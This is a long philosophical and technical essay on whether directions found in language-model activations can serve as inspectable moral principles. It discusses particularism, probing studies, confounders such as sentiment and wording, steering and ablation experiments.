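A direction can guide a machine's verdicts even if nobody wrote it into the program. Suppose the copying machine stored only two acts, returning a lost wallet and stealing one. An activation is nearer to the first exactly when its two entries add up to more than 1, which is the same as scoring above 0.71 along the direction (0.71, 0.71). The machine's verdicts would always follow that direction, although its program only measures distances. With four stored acts a direction is a decent approximation, and with thousands it might be a poor one. Dependence on a direction can therefore be a matter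 of degree, and a real network may depend on one fully, partly or not at all.

### The case for calling a direction a principle

If a model's verdicts do depend on a direction, as the scoring machine's do, then by some ordinary standards the direction is a better principle than most that people profess. Anyone can write it down as a list of numbers. It applies to every text the model can read, and it settles new cases without further deliberation, whereas someone applying "be kind" must still work out most of what it requires.

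An argument from moral philosophy makes it plausible that there is something for the direction to capture. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, start from the way descriptive facts change moral judgements. Someone may judge an act wrong because it broke a promise, then right on learning that breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again on learning that many more lives were lost as a result. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains the argument they build on this. People learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it fairly consistently to new acts. The best explanation is that wrong acts have something in common at the descriptive level that learners come to recognise, since it would otherwise be incredible that people apply one word to just these acts. This common feature may be enormously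 complicated, perhaps a long list of alternatives joined by "or".

A language model also learns from a finite number of cases and then judges new ones. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right about people, a model whose verdicts on unfamiliar acts match human ones has probably learned the same pattern or a similar one. A direction that predicts and produces those verdicts would make that pattern visible as a single number.

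The Andersons criticised Guarini's early network because it could not argue, but he later built one that shows what such a pattern can look like. It had 24 hidden units, which are the numbers a network computes between input and output, and it read each case one phrase at a time. The cases were again of killing and allowing to die, with Jack and Jill as the parties and a choice of six motives and eight consequences. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. When he ran a principal component analysis on the hidden units, the first component separated permissible cases from impermissible ones, as the Darmstadt direction did in BERT. The training did not specify which cases were alike, so this grouping was a by-product of learning the verdicts.

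The network's one-number summary of a case also broke down into considerations that a person could argue about. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, relief from extreme suffering and freedom from an imposed burden moved it the other way. Guarini describes these as contributory standards, meaning that each feature always counts in the same direction but its weight can vary. He checked some of them by testing fragments. The network classified the bare case "Jack kills Jill", which it had never seen, as impermissible. When a dummy phrase replaced the deed and the result was freedom from an imposed burden, it classified the case as permissible.

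The network classified killing to escape an imposed burden as impermissible in all 37 such cases, and an example that Guarini examined lay on the impermissible side of the first component. But when he measured its distance from the two groups of cases using all the hidden units, allowing for how widely each group spreads, it was closer to the permissible cases. Guarini attributes this to the network weighting the considerations twice. Freedom from the burden counts for more than the killing in the weights leading into the hidden units, but for less in the weights leading out of them. Even in a network this small, a researcher who relied on overall similarity in the hidden layer would have predicted the opposite verdict.

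### The particularists' reply

In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy replies to Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument against particularism. He argues that people can learn a moral concept from instances without those instances having the sort of similarity that only a believer in principles can accept. He draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who held that people mostly learn a concept through its typical members. They recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one, which would be odd if they were checking both for a feature that all birds share. Dancy also suggests that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules.

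The copying machine is a crude version of this proposal. It learns from four examples, classifies new cases, and agrees with the scoring machine about most of them, yet it has no threshold and no formula for wrongness. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could say that the acts it classes as wrong do have something in common, since each is closer to one of the two stored wrong acts than to either stored right act. That is true, but a shared feature so easily found can't support a principle. As Tsu observes, nobody would argue that morality can be codified by pointing out that all acts of stealing and killing are either stealing or killing. He adds that people apply the word "jade" quite consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemical composition. Successful generalisation is therefore weak evidence for one underlying principle, in people or in models.

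Guarini argued against a holist reading of his own results. If killing to escape a burden counted only as an indivisible whole, he argued, it would be a mystery why its separate parts shift cases so regularly across the network's space. This is a fair point against the most extreme holism, but it doesn't rule out that larger networks could learn verdicts in less regular ways.

Particularists also hold that a consideration may favour an act in one context and oppose it in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason to keep quiet, or no reason at all. A fixed direction is compatible with this, although its score is a sum with fixed weights, which looks like the arithmetic particularists reject. The weights apply to the entries of the activation,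 not to considerations such as funniness or killing. BERT scored "killing" as bad and "killing time" as fine with the same weights because the word "time" had changed the activation. The layers that produce the activation handle context, so whatever insight was needed to tell the two phrases apart came in before the dot product.

### Uncodifiability

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, gives a deeper reason to doubt that any formula could be the principle. In his view, a kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require, and this sensitivity is a sort of perceptual capacity. Such a person needn't have the concept of kindness and may think only that this is the thing to do. The sensitivity can't be a rule about other people's feelings, because sometimes the important fact is that an act would upset somebody and sometimes it is that somebody else has a right, and a kind person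 has to see which. McDowell argues that however subtle a code is, cases would turn up where applying it mechanically would seem wrong even to the person who wrote it.

McDowell supports this with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who has learned to add 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 correctly up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008. If he insists that he is still doing the same thing, the rule his teachers credited him with was never guiding him. Anyone's record contains only finitely many steps, so it is always compatible with a later divergence of this kind. McDowell concludes that people should stop picturing a mental mechanism that produces correct behaviour. Their confidence that others will go on as expected rests on shared human responses, which Wittgenstein called a form of life.

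Applied to a moral direction, the example is a strong objection to any inference from accuracy alone, since agreement on a thousand test cases is like agreement on the series up to 1000. It is a much weaker objection to the scoring machine, which is an actual mechanism rather than a picture of one. The researcher can open the machine, see that it multiplies, adds and compares, and work out what it will do with any activation. But she can't tell from the mechanism whether it will continue as people would want. The machine will apply its rule faithfully, but that rule may give 1004 where people expect 1002.

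In *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, Graff (2024) applies McDowell's argument to artificial moral agents and argues that it raises problems for both programmed and learned ones. His example of a programmed agent is a care robot that has to decide whether to alert a patient's family when the patient refuses his medicine. The answer depends partly on how the patient gets on with his relatives, and families can be overbearing or neglectful in too many ways for a finite list to cover. Graff argues that a more abstract condition, such as the family being "appropriately concerned", only moves the problem, because the robot then needs rules for what counts as appropriate concern.

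Graff uses the argument about the series against learned systems. Any set of training examples can be extended in indefinitely many ways. Children extend the examples as their elders do because they share a biology and an upbringing, and neural networks have neither. He points to image classifiers that change their answer completely when a picture is altered in ways a person would not notice. He argues that a good record therefore can't establish moral competence by itself.

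Part of Graff's argument is out of date. He assumes that a network is trained only on bare labels ("this act is wrong") and says that nobody can correct it by asking it to imagine another person's point of view. This fits a classifier such as Guarini's, but a current chatbot has learned from a vast record of people reproaching, excusing and explaining themselves to each other, and it will respond to that request, often aptly. A narrower form of Graff's worry still applies. An apt response only adds to the series of behaviour already observed, so assurance about the next case requires some other kind of evidence, such as a direction that demonstrably guides the verdicts.

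### Is the opacity only moved?

Graff's remark about relocation suggests an objection to treating a moral direction as an inspectable principle. The rule "wrong if w · h is below b" fits on one line, where w is the direction, h the model's activation at a given layer, and b the threshold. But h is the product of everything the network has computed up to that layer, and nobody has explained that computation. On this view, stating the rule only moves what needs explaining into h.

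The objection is even stronger than it looks, because a rule of this form is available for every language model free of charge. A model holds a list of weights for each word it can produce. To choose its next word, it takes the dot product of each list with the last layer's activation (after some rescaling), and a higher result makes the word more probable. "Wrong" therefore beats "fine" exactly when

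(u_wrong − u_fine) · h > 0

where u_wrong and u_fine are the lists for the two words. Scaled to length 1, the difference between the lists is a direction. It is explicit, it applies to every text, and the choice between the two words depends on it by construction. It also does nothing to answer a critic, since it restates how the model picks a word. If a one-line rule were enough to make a network transparent, no language model would ever have been opaque.

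Almost everyone agrees that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. In theory, then, there is a gigantic function from complete descriptions of acts to correct verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defenders and critics of moral principles generally agree that this function would not be a moral principle. It would be full of irrelevant detail and endless alternatives, and it would explain nothing. The three merits claimed for a direction are that it is explicit, is general and settles new cases. This function has them too, so they cannot be enough to make a direction a principle.

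Yet the objection goes too far if it rejects every rule that depends on something unexplained, because then no human judge would have an inspectable principle either. "Breaking a promise is wrong" also takes one line, and applying it depends on recognising a promise, which human brains do by processes that nobody can fully describe. The Andersons' medical rule refers to decisions that are not fully autonomous, and ethicists, not the program, judged how autonomous each decision was.

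A principle that guides verdicts differs from a summary of them in what it refers to. A rule is inspectable when people can identify and argue about the things it refers to independently of the judge, even if the judge's underlying processing is unexplained. For example, a person accused of breaking a promise can dispute whether she made one without examining her accuser's brain, because other people can recognise promises too. But people can dispute whether an activation has 0.37 in its 2,041st place only by running the model again.

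Guarini calls a standard surveyable if it is short enough for someone to use as a premise in practical reasoning. "Killing counts against an act" is surveyable, but a list of several thousand weights is not. He also distinguishes standards that are implicit in a network's weights from standards that a further process has extracted and stated. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), he interprets his network's internal space as structured by implicit reasons, but accepts that the network cannot offer reasons to itself or to others. Someone else has to state them, as he did when he listed what moved cases towards each end.

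Finding a direction in the middle of a network divides one unmanageable question into two smaller ones: what raises or lowers the score along that direction, and what the later layers do with the score. Unless researchers can answer the first, they have only replaced an unexplained verdict with an unexplained score. Guarini answered it for a network with 24 hidden units and a vocabulary of a few dozen phrases at most. If researchers could do the same for a large model, in terms such as harm and broken promises, what remained unexplained would resemble the unexplained part of human recognition and would not be a problem specific to machines.

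### Four tests

To serve as an inspectable principle, a direction has to pass tests of content, generality, guidance and justification. Philosophers have worked out criteria for when a language model's internal state represents something, and these help with the first three tests. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires that the state carry information about a property, that the system use that information, and that the state be able to misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, count an internal state as enough like a belief if it meets standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use.

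The content test asks whether the direction stands for right and wrong or for something that tends to go with them. Harding's requirement that misrepresentation be possible helps here. BERT scored "helping old people" well below plain "helping". That score is a mistake if the direction stands for right and wrong, but it may be accurate if the direction stands for how pleasant a phrase sounds, in which case the researcher who named the direction made the mistake. The direction's weights can't settle which it stands for. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) defends the view that language models capture a word's meaning through its relations to other words, so that two models with quite different dimensions can capture the same meaning. On that view, a researcher can't learn a direction's content from its weights alone. The researcher has to look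 at how texts lie along the direction, especially texts that describe something wrong without the features that usually accompany wrongness, or that have those features without describing anything wrong.

Generality requires the direction to work on new cases, which should include kinds other than those used to find it. This is the point of Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement. A direction found in stories about theft ought to work for betrayal. Coherence requires that a model not rate both "this act is wrong" and "this act is not wrong" as true. BERT, which had trouble with negation, might not have met this requirement. The choice of test cases matters because the two machines in the toy example agreed on every clear case and disagreed only on the banknote, which lay close to the boundary, where people most often want a principle.

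A direction guides verdicts only if they depend on it, a requirement both lists call use. The two machines show that changing the verdicts by pushing along the direction is not enough to establish this. A model passes in full only if its verdicts change when the score changes and stay the same when everything except the score changes. Few real networks are likely to pass as cleanly as the scoring machine, so the practical question is how much the verdicts depend on the direction. A pass is also stronger evidence the further the direction is from the output, since the free direction at the last layer passes perfectly.

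Neither list includes anything like justification, because a system can represent or believe something without having a good reason for it. The test for justification is whether citing the direction, or what it stands for, supports the verdict. Suppose someone trained a model on the verdicts of a society that condemned marriage between castes. The model's direction could stand for wrongness as that society conceived it, generalize to new cases and guide every verdict, yet citing it would give a couple no reason to separate. The Andersons' rule passes the test, at least in outline. A health worker can tell a patient that his refusal seems to come from confusion and that going without treatment would harm him. The patient may reply that he is not confused, and the two can then argue about whether he is.

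## Does the direction stand for right and wrong or for something that goes with them?

Descriptions of acts that people call wrong tend to use unpleasant words, and many of these acts involve weapons, theft or deceit. A probe learns whatever separates two groups of texts most easily, so a researcher who trains one on right and wrong acts may get a direction for one of these accompanying features, called confounders. Sentiment, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a text sounds, is the hardest confounder to exclude.

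| | Sounds pleasant | Sounds unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Right | baking a cake for a neighbour | amputating a gangrenous leg |
| Wrong | charming a widow out of her savings | torturing a prisoner |

A probe that reads only sentiment sorts the cake and the torture correctly and gets the other two acts wrong. If 85 of every 100 acts in a benchmark resemble the cake or the torture and the rest resemble the other two, this probe scores 85%, which is what Zou and colleagues reported for commonsense morality. We can't tell from the score alone whether a probe reads sentiment or right and wrong.

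A probe may also detect topic, wording or framing instead of right and wrong. If most of the wrong acts in a collection involve weapons, the probe may detect weapons. It may detect single words, such as "stole", regardless of their role in the sentence. If the researcher asks about some acts in terms of rules and others in terms of consequences, the probe may detect the form of the question.

### Reading words instead of acts

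The Darmstadt method turned out to depend heavily on single words. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth, Schramowski and colleagues (2022) tested it in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. They translated the verbs and question templates and computed a direction for each language. The scores' correlations with people's answers ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, about the same as BERT's in the original study.

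They then scored lines of film dialogue that exist in two languages. The scores below come from XLM-R, one model trained on many languages.

| English line | English score | Score of the German version |
|---|---|---|
| I'll strangle you! | −0.62 | 0.90 |
| Pure poison. | −0.69 | 0.65 |
| I did someone a favour. | 0.73 | −0.41 |
| Traitors like you! | 0.72 | −0.39 |

The German for "pure poison" is "pures Gift", and the model probably treated "Gift" as the English word. In the last line, it probably treated "like you" as friendly. The researchers picked these lines from the pairs with the largest disagreements, so the table shows how the method fails but not how often.

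The direction also failed on negated statements. To test the models on a standard questionnaire about moral attitudes, Hämmerl and colleagues had to delete "not" or "never" from two statements and reverse the sign of their scores by hand. They also reworded statements that condemned something in strongly negative terms, because the scores reflected those terms rather than the condemnation. Even after these changes, the scores did not match the average answers from any of the countries they compared.

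The method also gives a score to every sentence, including sentences with no moral content. "I really miss him" got 0.23 from an English model and −0.41 from XLM-R in German. "He values me" got 1.12 from a German model, higher than the score of any verb used to define the scale.

These were small models, and a current chatbot has no difficulty with "traitors like you". But the correlation of up to 0.86 came from short phrases built around one verb, where reading the words and judging the act give nearly the same answer. A high correlation on such phrases is weak evidence of whether a direction tracks the wording or the morality of the act.

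### What each control rules out

Researchers now use several controls against confounders, and each leaves something open.

| Control | Procedure | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control task | Train the same probe on random labels | That the probe could have fitted any labels at all | Every real confounder, including sentiment |
| Matched pairs | Change only a word or two between the two texts | Topic, length, sentence structure | The changed words themselves |
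| Word-count baseline | Train a classifier on which words occur, without the model | That vocabulary alone gives the result | Anything different words have in common, such as unpleasantness |
| New phrasings | Test on texts written to another pattern | Dependence on the training template | A confounder present in both sets |

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. If a probe does as well on random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy reflects its own flexibility and not what the model encodes.

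In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tests probes on training snapshots of OLMo-2 1B, a small base model from the Allen Institute for AI. Early in training, a probe reached 96% accuracy on matched pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". A word-count baseline with no access to the model reached 86%, so most of the probe's accuracy could be matched from vocabulary alone.

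So Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 harder pairs in which the verb stays the same and a milder word determines which action is wrong. In one pair, somebody lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. In another, a man gives his last loaf to a stranger who is either hungry or wealthy. The word counter scored only 63% on these pairs. There were four kinds of pair, which differed in motive, target, consequence or role. In the strictest test, the probe was trained on three kinds and tested on the fourth, which shared almost no contrasting words with the others. The probe scored 84.8%, and the word counter fell to 59.8%.

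This is good evidence that even a small model combines words into something like the moral character of an act, though it does not fully rule out sentiment. A word counter learns nothing about words it has not seen, but a model's activations already encode that "humiliate" and "hurt" are both unpleasant, so a probe that tracked sentiment could carry over from one kind of pair to another. Some pairs count against this explanation. For example, "hungry" sounds worse than "wealthy" but makes the gift better. The probe was also at least 80% accurate on each of the four kinds of pair, which would be surprising if it only tracked how pleasant the words were.

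### Separate directions for separate concerns

Much of the recent work takes its categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004. The theory holds that people's moral judgements draw on a few innate concerns. These are the five that Yu and colleagues studied and liberty, which was added later. Each has a characteristic violation, such as harm for care or betrayal for loyalty. People weight the concerns differently across cultures and across the American political spectrum. The theory calls care, fairness and liberty "individualizing" because they protect persons, and loyalty, authority and sanctity "binding" because they hold communities together.

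Critics dispute moral foundations theory's claim that moral concerns are innate, and Suhler and Churchland called its choice of concerns contrived. Curry and colleagues instead propose seven domains based on forms of cooperation. A bigger limit for justifying judgments is that the theory describes what people moralise about but doesn't cover whether they are right to. In the theory's sense, a society that forbids marriage between castes cares about sanctity, whether or not the ban is right.

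Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, used the five original concerns to test whether moral directions found in one language also work in another. In Llama 3.1, they trained ten probes on English sentences, one for the virtue and one for the vice of each concern, and ten on Chinese sentences. They then tested each probe on the other language. The probes for degradation, the vice opposed to sanctity, transferred well both ways. Those for cheating, loyalty as a virtue and defiance of authority transferred poorly both ways. Others worked only one way. The Chinese probe for care did 28 percentage points better on English than the English probe did on Chinese, while the English probe for sanctity as a virtue did 30 points better on Chinese than the Chinese probe did on English.

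Hu and colleagues conclude that English and Chinese have shared but different moral subspaces (sets of directions). They suggest, for example, that the Chinese idea of *ren*, or benevolence, covers more than the Western idea of avoiding harm. The asymmetry could also come from the texts. An AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the sentences around keywords from an English and a Chinese dictionary of moral vocabulary, and a probe trained on the more varied set would generalise better whatever its language. The keywords also weaken the test, because a multilingual model represents "compassion" and its Chinese equivalent similarly, so even a probe that responds only to single words could transfer between the languages.

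Adding the directions to the model while it wrote gives some further evidence about what they represent. Given the opening "Seeing the sacred altar in the temple", the unsteered model continued with a memory of a story its narrator's mother had told. With the sanctity direction added, the narrator bowed in reverence. A more pleasant tone doesn't explain that change, since the memory was already pleasant. In the examples for care and loyalty, the new text was also kinder, so sentiment would explain those changes just as well. The directions were also not cleanly separate, since adding the fairness or loyalty direction also raised the probe's reading for respect for authority.

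*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, a second study by Reblitz-Richardson, examines how such directions relate to each other. It covers two base models with 1.5 and 7.3 billion parameters and a third with a different architecture. For each of six moral concerns, the study used 32 pairs of sentences to train a probe and 8 to test it. In each pair, one sentence touches on the concern and the other is neutral. The resulting directions therefore separate moral from neutral subject matter. A high score indicates that a sentence is about loyalty or betrayal, for example, but not whether anyone acted rightly.

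The study compares the six directions by their cosines, which would be close to 1 if all six were one detector of moral matters and close to 0 if they had nothing in common. At a middle layer of the smallest model, the average was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Reblitz-Richardson calls this integration, meaning that the directions are distinct but share a component. Six probes built in the same way for non-moral concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) averaged 0.013, almost a right angle, so the shared component is not something that any six probes would have.

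A further check compared all the non-moral sentences with one common set of neutral sentences, instead of comparing each with its own matched sentence. The average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure. The subtracted texts had created this resemblance, which shows how easily the choice of comparison can produce one.

The study's six directions span five effective dimensions, meaning that five principal components cover at least 90% of the variation among them. This rules out a single moral detector but shows nothing more, because five is the most that six directions can span once their average is subtracted, and six random directions also span five.

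The directions also depend a good deal on the texts used to compute them. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed them in the larger model from 30 short scenarios that other researchers had written and tested on people. The cosine between the old and new directions for the same concern was 0.19 for care, 0.07 for authority and at most 0.21 for any concern. Directions for different concerns within the original set were more alike, with an average cosine of 0.41 when computed by the same method at a nearby layer. Some of this is noise, because each new direction came from only five scenarios, but a critic could fairly ask which of the two directions for care is the model's.

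### Conflicts between concerns

The same study includes 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of concerns. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to tell the dilemmas from neutral texts, then measured how much of the probe's direction lay in the plane spanned by the two concerns' directions. The average was 11.8%, compared with 4.4% for the planes of unrelated concerns. Within the plane, the two concerns contributed almost equally.

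Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that the model represents the conflict itself rather than a settled judgement about it. The equal contributions suggest that neither concern had dropped out. However, the probes were trained to tell dilemmas from neutral texts, not to find a verdict, so they could have missed one encoded elsewhere in the activation. About 88% of each direction also lies outside the plane. Reblitz-Richardson proposes that some of this may encode tension or trade-offs, but also notes that the dilemmas read like stories while the single-concern sentences are plain statements, and a probe can pick up that difference too.

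### Emotional charge and plain goodness

None of these comparisons separates moral content from emotional charge. Betrayal, cruelty and desecration are upsetting as well as wrong, and the component that the six moral directions share could be a response to upsetting text in general. The non-moral comparison set doesn't settle this, because only one of its six concepts, sentiment, concerns feeling. Probes for emotionally charged but morally neutral topics, such as illness or a lucky win, each paired with matched neutral text, would settle it. Reblitz-Richardson describes a control of this kind as the way to decide the question with the least work, but did not run it.

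Two studies give reason to take seriously the possibility that a moral direction stands for emotional tone rather than right and wrong. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) kept the topic of a text fixed while switching its news from good to bad, and found that models encode the difference as a separate direction that can be used to steer them. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested the effect of adding a narrator's feelings to moral situations without changing the act. Models judged the act more acceptable when the feelings were positive and less acceptable when they were negative. This reversed up to 20% of their yes-or-no judgements, although more capable models were less affected.

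The overlap goes beyond emotion. Besides their moral pairs, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence, such as checking a surprising statistic before citing it or just trusting it. They also wrote pairs in which nobody does anything, such as a harvest after steady rain or after severe drought. They computed the difference of class means from the non-moral norms alone and added it to the activations. All 14 models they tested then rated everything more favourably, including the moral phrases and the harvests. The directions from the moral pairs and from the non-moral norms had cosines between 0.72 and 0.94. *Value Entanglement* (2026) similarly compares ratings of the morality of actions with ratings of the grammaticality of sentences, and reports that some models conflate different kinds of good.

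Subtracting the average activation for wrong acts from the average for right ones therefore gives, to a large extent, a direction for better and worse. The models still distinguish morality from other standards, such as manners. Liga and colleagues had them complete a phrase followed by "is a matter of". In 81% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, the standard given the highest probability was the one human annotators had chosen, compared with 20% by chance. A classifier trained on the activations could also distinguish driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, a moral matter, from driving off without fastening your own, a matter of prudence. It classified about 90% of such pairs correctly.

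The direction for "this is a moral matter" had quite different effects from the one for better and worse. Adding it made the models more likely to call a matter moral, but it also lowered their evaluations of every kind of phrase. The models may therefore represent wrongness in two parts, one for how bad something is and one for the standard by which it is bad. Liga and colleagues had the models complete short phrases with words like "good" and "wrong", and did not test how the models answer in conversation.

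### Rules, consequences and the form of a question

Even a direction for moral reasoning, as opposed to moral verdicts, may pick up the wording of the question. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, tested whether models distinguish judging an act by rules from judging it by its effects. Shi took examples from three existing collections of everyday moral situations and attached one of two kinds of question to each. A typical rule question was "Given the social rule that …, is this action acceptable?" The other kind asked whether the action was acceptable considering its outcomes and effects on those involved. For each kind, the correct answer according to the collections' labels was "acceptable" in half the examples and "unacceptable" in the other half. Without this balance, a direction for rules might simply be a direction for strictness.

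Shi trained one probe to tell rule questions from consequence questions and another to tell permissible from prohibited acts. The probes were trained on three instruction-tuned models, each from a different developer and with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the Qwen model, scores along the first probe's direction had a correlation of 0.90 with the type of question and 0.03 with the permissible-or-prohibited label. Scores along the second probe's direction had a correlation of 0.86 with the label and 0.02 with the type of question. The other two models gave similar results, so the two distinctions do not reduce to a single scale of strictness.

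Both probes correctly classified all 240 held-out examples from the same collections. On the task of recognising the framing, a classifier that counted words was also right every time, because the wording of the question templates reveals the framing. Shi therefore wrote 32 new items by hand, in phrasings that do not occur in the collections.

| Method of telling rule from consequence framing | Held-out benchmark examples | New phrasings |
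|---|---|---|
| Counting single words | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Counting pairs of words | 1.000 | 0.438 |
| Probe on activations | 1.000 | 0.594 |
| Hand-written keyword detector | 0.879 | 0.750 |

On the new phrasings the probe got 19 of 32 items right, and guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in five. The keyword detector, a fixed list of telltale expressions that needs no language model, got 24. The probe also failed when the opening wording didn't distinguish the two kinds of question. Shi trained it on three of the four sources of examples and tested it on the fourth, holding out each source in turn. Accuracy was at least 90% on three of the sources and 51.7% on the other, in which both kinds of question begin with almost the same words.

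The verdict probe matched the collections' labels on all 240 examples, but the model's own answers agreed with those labels only 61.3% of the time. So the verdict direction does not simply reflect the answer the model is about to give. Either the model encodes the right answer and often gives another, or the probe relies on cues in the texts that correlate with the labels. Shi does not report how the verdict probe performed on the new phrasings, which would help distinguish these explanations.

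Shi also steered the Qwen model along the framing direction and measured the change in the log-odds of "acceptable" against "unacceptable". The log-odds rose by 2.0 for rule questions about permissible acts, which multiplies the odds by about 7.6, and by 2.9 for rule questions about prohibited acts. At a weaker setting, steering along the framing direction moved the log-odds by 1.7 on average, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for random directions.

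It is less clear which way steering along the direction shifts the model's answers. In Shi's main results, steering raises the log-odds for rule questions about permissible acts by 2.0, but in the layer-by-layer results, steering at the same strength and layer lowers them by 1.1. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, and until someone does, the steering results cannot show that the direction makes the model more permissive under rules.

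Shi relies most on another steering result. Ten of the hand-written scenarios have a rule version and a consequence version with opposite correct answers. In one, a doctor has a single dose of medicine for a child and for a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list. Giving it to the older patient is acceptable if the doctor must follow the first-come rule, and unacceptable if the doctor considers the sixty or so extra years the child would live. Steering raised the model's accuracy on the rule versions from 4 out of 10 to 7 and left it at 8 out of 10 on the consequence versions. Shi argues that a general push towards "acceptable" would have changed answers in both groups. However, the difference amounts to three answers, and Shi allows that the model may have been too confident about the consequence versions for any push to change them. Removing the directions from the activations had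 almost no selective effect, so Shi does not claim that the model depends on them.

Shi concludes that the directions are sensitive to the style of a moral question, and that a model that separates the two kinds has told apart "two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory". The probe beat both word counters on new phrasings, and the steering results suggest that it picks up more than a template, but the keyword detector did better still. When Shi gave the model neutral prompts, the score along the framing direction barely correlated (−0.06) with whether the model went on to reason from rules or from consequences. If the direction stood for a way of reasoning, the score should track how the model reasons even when the prompt is neutral.

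### One direction or several?

The number of moral directions found in a model depends partly on how many the researcher looks for. Six probes will always give six directions, and Yu and colleagues obtained five because they started from five foundations. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the activations for moral sentences without using labels, the groups hardly matched the concerns of moral foundations theory (0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). The directions also did not show the theory's split between individualizing and binding concerns, but the test could not have detected it, because there are only ten ways to make such a split with six concerns.

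The findings fit best with a broad direction for better and worse, used across many standards, together with information about which concern is at stake. The broad direction is the more natural candidate for a single principle because it is so general, but its generality also makes it less informative. It puts a theft, a rude remark and a drought on the same scale, so someone who learned that her act scored low would not know whether it was wrong, impolite or unlucky.

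If Reblitz-Richardson's probes are a guide, the direction also lacks a fixed dividing line. Probes trained on plain statements about authority and loyalty did little better than chance at classifying dilemmas written as stories. The same directions still ranked the moral text above its neutral counterpart more than 90% of the time. The cut-off failed to carry over because the scores as a whole shift with the style of writing. A rule such as "wrong if the score is below b" would need a different b for a story and for a bare statement, and somebody would have to decide which b to use for a text that mixes the two.

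Separate directions for separate concerns come closer to giving reasons. A person can dispute "This betrays a friend", and the Andersons' medical program used a short list of such considerations. But concerns can conflict, as in an example from Hu and colleagues in which a son kills the man who cheated his elderly mother out of her life savings. The act may score high on loyalty and very low on care, and the two scores do not settle whether it was wrong. The principle in the Andersons' program was its rule for combining duties. In a language model with several moral directions, the principle would be how the later layers weigh the scores against each other, and none of these studies measures those weights.

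## Does the model use the direction when it reaches a verdict?

A probe can be accurate even if the model's later layers never use the moral score it computes, in which case they cannot weigh that score against others. The probe is the researcher's formula, and the model may compute nothing like it. To test whether later layers use the score, researchers interfere with the model while it runs.

### What each method can establish

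A probe shows that simple arithmetic can extract the information from an activation. Steering shows that adding the direction can change the output. Removing the direction, or ablation, tests whether the output depended on it. In patching, researchers copy activations from the model's run on one text into its run on another, one layer or component at a time, to find which parts of the model carry the difference between the texts to the answer.

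A probe's accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model uses the activations the probe reads. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on a vision model that counts objects. In the middle layers, probes could barely read the count from the parts of the image that contained objects, yet changing the activations for those parts changed the model's answer. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from the same parts, but changing the activations didn't affect the answer.

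Steering can also mislead, as when the push along the moral direction made the copying machine accept a theft. Liga and colleagues checked for this by comparing their better-or-worse direction with 20 random ones. Their direction changed the models' evaluations more than any random one did, and about four times as much as a typical one, but 3 of the 20 had at least half its effect. The push was also large, at 52% of the length of the activation it altered.

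To ablate a direction v, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

The new score is zero for every text. We can apply this to the scoring machine, which bases its verdict on the score along v = (0.6, 0.8), and to the copying machine, which repeats the nearest stored verdict.

| Act | Activation h | After ablation | Scoring machine | Copying machine |
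|---|---|---|---|---|
| returning a lost wallet | (4, −1) | (3.0, −2.3) | no verdict | wrong (was acceptable) |
| keeping a promise | (−2, 3) | (−2.7, 2.0) | no verdict | acceptable |
| stealing a wallet | (2, −3) | (2.7, −2.0) | no verdict | wrong |
| breaking a promise | (−4, 1) | (−3.0, 2.3) | no verdict | acceptable (was wrong) |

After the subtraction, the scoring machine can no longer reach a verdict. But two of the copying machine's four verdicts also reverse, even though it does not contain v, because the subtraction happens to move those activations closer to a different stored act. Changed verdicts are therefore good evidence that a model uses the direction only if removing random directions changes far fewer verdicts. A model may also use the direction even when removing it leaves the verdict unchanged, since the network may have a second way to compute the same answer.

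*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* includes ablations of this kind, but without the random comparison. Removing the direction for one moral concern from the larger base model damaged its continuations about that concern more than those about others. Adding the direction had the opposite effect, in proportion to the amount added. Reblitz-Richardson calls these checks preliminary and does not claim they show that the model uses the direction.

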